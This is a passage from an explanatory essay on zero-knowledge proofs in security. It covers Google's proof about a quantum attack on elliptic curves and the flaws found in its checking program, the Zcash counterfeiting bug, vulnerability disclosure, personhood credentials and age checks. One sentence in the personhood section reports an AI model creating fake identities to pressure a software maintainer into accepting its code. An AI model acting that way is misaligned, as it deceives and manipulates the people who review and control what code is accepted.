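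A reasonable compromise is to wait one to three days before installing ordinary updates, but to install security fixes without the wait. Attackers will then have a reason to present malware as an urgent fix, so a label on the package should not be enough to skip the wait. The hospital could require a public advisory that names the exact version and comes from someone other than the package's publisher. It would then install that version rather than the newest one.

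If the vulnerable program does not need to be reachable from the internet, the hospital has a third option. It can block outside access at once, then wait a day to see whether problems with the patch emerge before installing it. Shriki found that nearly one in ten of about 3,000 public LiteLLM servers accepted a default master key or required no login. Their owners could fix that immediately without installing anything.

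## Google's zero-knowledge proof of an unpublished attack on elliptic curves

Zero-knowledge proofs help when someone has to convince people who should not see the evidence, though they do not keep intruders out of a computer. Google needed to convince people in this way in March 2026, after its quantum computing team had found a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography with far fewer resources than earlier methods needed.

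### A proof in 20 rounds

Suppose Alice wants to convince Bob that she knows a secret number without telling him what it is. They do all their arithmetic with remainders after division by 77. Alice's secret is 10. Its square, 100, leaves a remainder of 23, and she publishes the 23. They then play several rounds of a game:

1. Alice picks a fresh random number, say 6, and sends Bob its square, 36.
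2. Bob tosses a coin.
3. On heads, Alice reveals the 6, and Bob checks that its square is 36.
4. On tails, Alice reveals 6 × 10 = 60. Bob squares it and gets 3,600, which leaves a remainder of 58. He then multiplies the two numbers he already has, 36 × 23 = 828, which also leaves 58, so he accepts.

A cheat who doesn't know the secret can prepare for heads or for tails but not for both. To prepare for tails, for example, the cheat picks the answer 4 in advance and works backwards to an opening number of 71, since 71 × 23 leaves the same remainder as 4². If the coin lands on heads, the cheat needs a square root of 71 and is stuck. Anyone who could answer both ways could divide one answer by the other and get the secret, so they would know it after all. A cheat therefore passes each round with a probability of 1/2, and survives 20 rounds with a probability of

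(1/2)^20 = 1 in 1,048,576.

Bob learns nothing about the secret, 10. He sees either a random number or the secret multiplied by a random number that Alice never shows him. He could have written out the whole conversation alone by choosing the coin tosses first and working backwards, as the cheat does. With a number as small as 77, Bob could find the secret by trying every possibility. A real version uses a number of 600 digits or more that is the product of two secret primes. Nobody knows a practical way to find square roots with an ordinary computer without those primes.

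A zero-knowledge proof needs three properties. Completeness means an honest person with a true statement can convince the other side. Soundness means nobody can prove a false statement, except with a tiny probability. Zero knowledge means the other side learns only that the statement is true. An attacker is mostly interested in soundness, because a flaw in it could let them prove false statements.

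Bob can't toss coins for everyone on the internet who might want to check a proof, so Alice can prepare all the rounds at once, hash her opening numbers and read the coin tosses from the bits of the hash. Changing any opening number changes the hash, so she can't choose the tosses, but she can retry in private until she gets tosses that let a false proof pass. With 20 rounds that would take about a million attempts, which a computer can make in seconds, so published proofs aim for odds of around 1 in 2^128 for each attempt.

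### Proving that a program ran correctly

Newer systems can prove that an entire program ran correctly on secret data. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers and publishes the total. If a user runs it on 2 and 3, readers can check that the program produced 5, but they can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

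Software called a zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, does this. It translates the program into instructions for a very simple processor and records the processor's contents after each instruction as a row in a table. Each row must follow from the one before it according to the processor's rules, which the zkVM writes as equations.

A reader could check the equations by going through the table, but the table contains the secret. The zkVM therefore turns it into a polynomial, a formula such as 3x² + 2x + 1 but with about as many terms as the table has rows. Two different polynomials with a million terms can agree at fewer than a million values of x. Suppose one false row produces a different polynomial from the correct one, and the check uses a value picked at random from 2^128 possibilities. The chance of missing the error is then at most about

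10^6 ÷ (3.4 × 10^38) ≈ 3 × 10^−33.

Real systems are more complicated, but this is the main idea. A few random checks can cover a computation of any length, as long as the prover has to fix the polynomial before learning where the checks will fall. Checking the proof is quick, but producing it is slow and takes a lot of computing power because the prover has to encode every step.

### What Google proved

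*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates what a quantum computer would need to break the elliptic curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use for signatures. One of its two designs needs 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) and 90 million Toffoli gates (the elementary operations that largely determine the running time). The other needs 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates.

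Each logical qubit consists of many unreliable physical ones. The team estimates that the attack would need under half a million physical qubits, which is nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates but still more than any existing quantum computer has.

The team had published its earlier attacks in full, but this time it withheld the circuits, the exact sequences of quantum operations. Gidney (2026), who found the improvement, explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that colleagues worried in particular about hardware makers, some of whom might not replace vulnerable cryptography in time. Gidney puts the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within years at between 10% and 50%. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* points out that an unsupported estimate can itself damage confidence in a currency. The team therefore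 supported its claim with a zero-knowledge proof instead of publishing the circuits.

Google wrote a program that takes a secret circuit and simulates it. The circuit performs point addition, a basic calculation on the curve that accounts for most of the attack's computation. The program publishes a hash of the circuit, tests the circuit on 9,024 inputs, and checks that it stays within stated limits on qubits and gates. SP1, a zero-knowledge virtual machine, then proves that the program ran and that the circuit passed.

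The test inputs come from the circuit itself, through a hash function, so Google couldn't pick easy ones. A circuit that gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs would pass all the tests with a probability of at most

0.99^9,024 ≈ 2^−130.

A circuit that is wrong on 1% of inputs is good enough for an attacker, because the whole attack would then fail at most 1% of the time.

The proof covers a single point addition. The full attack needs 28 of them, each with about 200,000 extra gates, so for the design with fewer gates the total is

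28 × (2.1 million + 0.2 million) ≈ 64 million,

which fits within the published 70 million. This part of the argument uses methods that other researchers had already published, and nobody seems to dispute it.

The running time is less certain, because a proof about a circuit can't establish how fast a future machine will be. Babbush and colleagues assume that the machine's control system reacts in ten microseconds and add 50% for overhead, so 70 million gates would take about 18 minutes. The attacker can do half of that work before knowing which key to break, which leaves about nine minutes, slightly less than the ten minutes Bitcoin takes on average to record a group of transactions. If the control system were ten times slower, the nine minutes would become 90.

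### The false proof

On 17 April, about two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits published a proof of its own. Google's original verification software accepted it.

| Proved limits for one point addition | Google, fewer gates | Google, fewer qubits | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17 million | 17 million | 8.3 million |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2.1 million | 2.7 million | 0 |

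The circuit behind the new proof was useless because it relied on operations that a quantum computer cannot perform, and it used almost six million Toffoli gates. The Trail of Bits researcher had found memory and logic mistakes in Google's simulation program that made it accept the circuit and undercount its gates. An expert would have been suspicious of a count of zero, but the same mistakes could have produced a proof for a believable count, such as two million, that nobody could have distinguished from a genuine one.

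The mathematics of the proof worked. SP1 correctly proved that Google's program had run and accepted the circuit. But the program, which was part of the trusted computing base along with the compiler and SP1 itself, had bugs. Some of them came from unsafe Rust code, as in Firecracker. Google's programmers presumably skipped the usual checks because each one adds to the computation needed to produce a proof.

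Google fixed the program without changing the circuits, and the second version of its paper has the same date as the Trail of Bits article. Trail of Bits says the mistakes do not affect Google's scientific claims, and there is no reason to think Google exploited them. Until the fix, however, a sceptical reader had little evidence for the claims beyond Google's own statement. The researcher could find the mistakes only because Google had published the program with good documentation, so publishing the checking code initially did more for the proof's credibility than the cryptography did.

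### Two months of secrecy

*Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026), published on 1 June, gives a complete design that needs about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and between 6.5% and 10% fewer Toffoli gates. According to Gidney, Schrottenloher worked out the key ideas from papers Google's team had published earlier. The team had not expected its secret to last the year.

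A public contest, in which AI agents did much of the work, then improved on Google's result. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 100 people and their agents competed to reduce the product of the number of qubits and the number of Toffoli gates. The best score fell from 10.75 billion at the start to 1.50 billion by 26 July, compared with about 2.99 billion for Google's design with fewer gates.

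The contest's task was somewhat easier than Google's, because one of the two points was ordinary data rather than quantum data. Long and colleagues also built a version without this simplification, which used 1,162 qubits and about 1.68 million gates. The product of the two is 1.96 billion, roughly a third below Google's figure, though the two teams count resources slightly differently.

Gidney now thinks that Google should have published openly, and expects this kind of secrecy to fail again. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. A proof also shows criminals or governments exactly whom to threaten for the details. The first two objections would also apply if AI companies used such proofs for the weaknesses they have kept secret since this year's discoveries.

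Trail of Bits objects to treating a proof as a substitute for eventual disclosure, because defenders and other researchers need technical details. The proof benefited Google only briefly. It was the best evidence available to outsiders for about six weeks, from the repaired version in April until Schrottenloher's paper in June gave them a circuit to inspect.

### A missing check in Zcash

Google's mistake cost nobody any money, but a similar one in the cryptocurrency Zcash could have been ruinous. Zcash's Orchard system uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a payment is valid without revealing the amount or the people involved. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026), written by the people who handled the discovery, explains that one rule in the proved statement was incomplete, so a false calculation could pass. The flaw had existed since Orchard launched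 in May 2022 and would have let an attacker create unlimited counterfeit coins.

Taylor Hornby, a security engineer hired to look for such problems, found it on 29 May 2026 with Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released the day before. Hornby also wrote a complete exploit and confirmed that it worked on a private test network. Zcash's developers deployed a fix within days. Schneier on Security's *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed* (2026) comments that Hornby found the flaw "fast enough to be embarrassing".

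On an ordinary blockchain, anyone can add up the coins and notice extra ones, but Orchard's amounts are secret, so no cryptographic test can show whether somebody used the flaw before June. Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone did, because expert cryptographers had missed the flaw for years. Their argument is reasonable for most of that time, but less so for the last few months before June, when attackers could have had capable AI models too.

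Zcash responded by opening a new private pool, Ironwood, on 28 July and limiting how much could leave the old one, Orchard. Suppose people had put 100 coins into Orchard and a counterfeiter had secretly added 20. Only 100 can come out, so the total supply stays correct, but if the counterfeiter withdraws first, honest owners lose 20 coins. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug*, a post on a specialist blog about quantum security, reports that Ironwood came with a machine-checked proof of more than 2,700 theorems showing that its balances add up. Formal verification suits this problem because "nobody can create coins from nothing" is a short specification.

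### Elliptic curves and hash functions

A proof system also relies on some mathematical problem being hard. Many systems in use rely on a problem about elliptic curves that a large quantum computer could solve. An attacker with such a computer could prove false statements.

| Basis | Proof systems | Effect of a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curves | Groth16, Halo 2, Bulletproofs, PLONK in its common form with KZG commitments | Attackers can forge proofs |
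| Hash functions | STARKs, Plonky2, Plonky3, Binius | Designers may need longer hashes and more checks |

Google's proof uses both. SP1 first produces a hash-based STARK, but its STARKs do not yet hide the secret input, so it wraps the result in a small Groth16 proof that does. Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that a quantum computer like the one they describe could forge their proof. This hardly matters for a claim made in 2026, when no such computer exists. Forgery is a much greater concern for Zcash, because its new pool still uses Halo 2 and has to reject false proofs for as long as people keep money in it.

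Hash-based systems are the safer choice against quantum computers, but they can still have coding mistakes. In March, OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reported that six zkVMs could be made to accept mathematically impossible statements. All six had a mistake in the step that replaces Bob's coin tosses with a hash. Most of the repairs took a line or two, according to *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug*. Trail of Bits had described the same type of error in 2022.

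That step may be unsafe even if the code is correct. The standard argument for its safety treats the hash function as perfectly random, which no real function is. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) presents practical attacks that exploit this difference. Anyone choosing a proof system therefore has to examine the particular protocol as well as the hash function.

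### Proving that a software flaw exists

A researcher who finds a software flaw may not want to reveal the details until the software's maker takes it seriously. SIEVE, a DARPA research programme, tried to solve this problem with zero-knowledge proofs, in which the researcher proves that some secret input makes a published program do something it should never do, such as write outside its memory.

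DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) describes the first demonstrations. Trail of Bits proved that it could open a smart lock without revealing how. The statements it proved were 86 megabytes to 1.1 gigabytes in size, and the proofs took up to 256 seconds to check on a desktop computer. Galois took about eight minutes to prove that grit, a small image-conversion tool, had a memory flaw.

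Larger programs followed. Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cheesecloth*, proved the existence of Heartbleed, the 2014 OpenSSL flaw that leaked servers' memory, and of a memory error in FFmpeg. Galois' *Advancing the State of the Art in Zero Knowledge Proofs* gives the time each proof took:

| Program with the flaw | Early time | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| grit | 17 minutes (October 2020) | 1 minute 33 seconds |
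| FFmpeg | 1 hour 47 minutes (April 2021) | 10 minutes 29 seconds |
| OpenSSL | 2 days 23 hours (April 2022) | 7 hours 45 minutes |

All of these became roughly ten times faster, but the researchers were proving flaws that were already known. Babbush and colleagues found no earlier case of anyone using the method to disclose something new.

Anthropic's ledger of AI-found flaws uses hashes instead of zero-knowledge proofs. Each hash covers the description of a flaw, the affected code and the steps to reproduce the problem, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). A hash takes a fraction of a second to calculate, whereas generating proofs as slow as the OpenSSL one for all 7,349 entries would take a single machine about six and a half years.

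The hash commits Anthropic to what it wrote but does not prove that the flaw is real. Maintainers need that evidence because they receive so many mistaken AI-written reports, and they need the details to write a patch. A zero-knowledge proof would provide only the evidence, while a private report with a working test case provides both with almost no effort.

The proofs make more sense when the two sides don't trust each other. A researcher could show a hospital regulator that a pump has a serious flaw its manufacturer denies, without revealing how to exploit it. The proof would cover only the software version and kind of failure specified in its statement. It could not show whether an attacker can reach the pump over the hospital's network, and it would not force the manufacturer to act.

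### Personhood credentials

Mythos 5 created several fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting its code. Websites have traditionally limited fake accounts by requiring users to solve puzzles or provide phone numbers, but AI attackers can increasingly solve the puzzles and buy the numbers. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing who they are.

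An issuer, such as a government office, checks that each applicant is a person and gives each of them only one credential. The person's phone stores a secret number tied to that credential. When the person joins a website, the phone hashes the secret with the site's name to make a tag. It then proves in zero knowledge that it holds a valid credential and calculated the tag correctly. The same person always gets the same tag on a given site, so the site can refuse a second account. Tags on different sites look unrelated, so the sites cannot use them to match their records.

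This doesn't stop people from letting an AI agent use their account or from selling their credentials, but it makes fake accounts more expensive. If people sell credentials for €50 each, an attacker who wants 10,000 accounts on a site would pay €500,000, whereas today they might create them for very little. That would deter someone sending cheap spam, but probably not a government trying to influence an election. An agent that needed only three or four convincing contributors to deceive a small software project could buy the credentials for €200 or less.

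The issuer is another weak point. A corrupt official could issue credentials for people who don't exist, and because the credentials are anonymous, websites would have trouble noticing. Adler and colleagues' system is a proposal, and governments have so far moved faster on anonymous age checks, which are related but simpler.

### Anonymous age checks

About half of US states have some kind of online age verification law (Barnett, 2026, *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Aren't Age Verification Silver Bullets*), and the UK and the EU are also pressing websites to check ages. Uploading a passport to every such website would create collections of personal data that thieves look for. With a zero-knowledge proof, a phone can instead show that it holds a government-signed identity document proving that its owner is over 18.

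Google released a library for this, called Longfellow, in July 2025. Frigo, Geoghegan and Shelat stress in *Longfellow Zero Knowledge Credentials* that it works with digital identity documents that governments already issue, so nobody has to replace them. Google gave the library to a foundation under Linux Foundation Europe in September 2026, as Shelat (2026) announced in *Our latest Linux Foundation Europe donation*. ISRG, the non-profit behind the Let's Encrypt certificate service, is writing its own version in Rust, which a partner plans to build into a European identity wallet.

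Shelat's description of Longfellow as quantum-safe is true only of the proof, because the identity documents Longfellow works with carry elliptic-curve signatures. An attacker with a large quantum computer could forge a document and then use Longfellow to produce a correct proof that its signature is valid. Governments would have to reissue the documents with post-quantum signatures to prevent this.

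The code has also had ordinary flaws. Trail of Bits' *Google Longfellow* (2025) lists 13 issues, two of high severity, from a review that took almost five weeks. One of the two would have let someone bypass the check the library was built to perform, on an attribute such as age.

The European Commission launched its own age-verification app in April 2026 and later that month urged member states to adopt it quickly. It is unclear how much the app relies on zero-knowledge proofs. *Technical issues with Age Attestation that make it a bad idea* (Babenhauserheide, 2026), which criticises the scheme, notes that its specification recommends but does not require them.

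TechRadar's *First your age, next your identity* (2026) reports that the security researcher Paul Moore bypassed the app soon after its launch, and again after the Commission released a stronger version in July. One of the July methods is especially hard to block. According to Approov, a company that sells app security, it passes a website's request to a distant phone running the real app with a real adult's credential. The answer is genuine, so better cryptography would not help. Moore told TechRadar that the concept would fail "even if the implementation were perfect".

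The weakness comes partly from the privacy. If an age check reveals nothing except "over 18", a website can't distinguish 1,000 adults from one adult's phone answering for 1,000 teenagers. Adding site-specific tags, as in personhood credentials, would let a website detect when the same phone comes back and limit it to one account, but it would also make visitors recognisable whenever they returned to that site. People lose little by this on a social network where they log in anyway, but on a website they want to visit without leaving any record, the loss may outweigh the benefit of stopping some teenagers.
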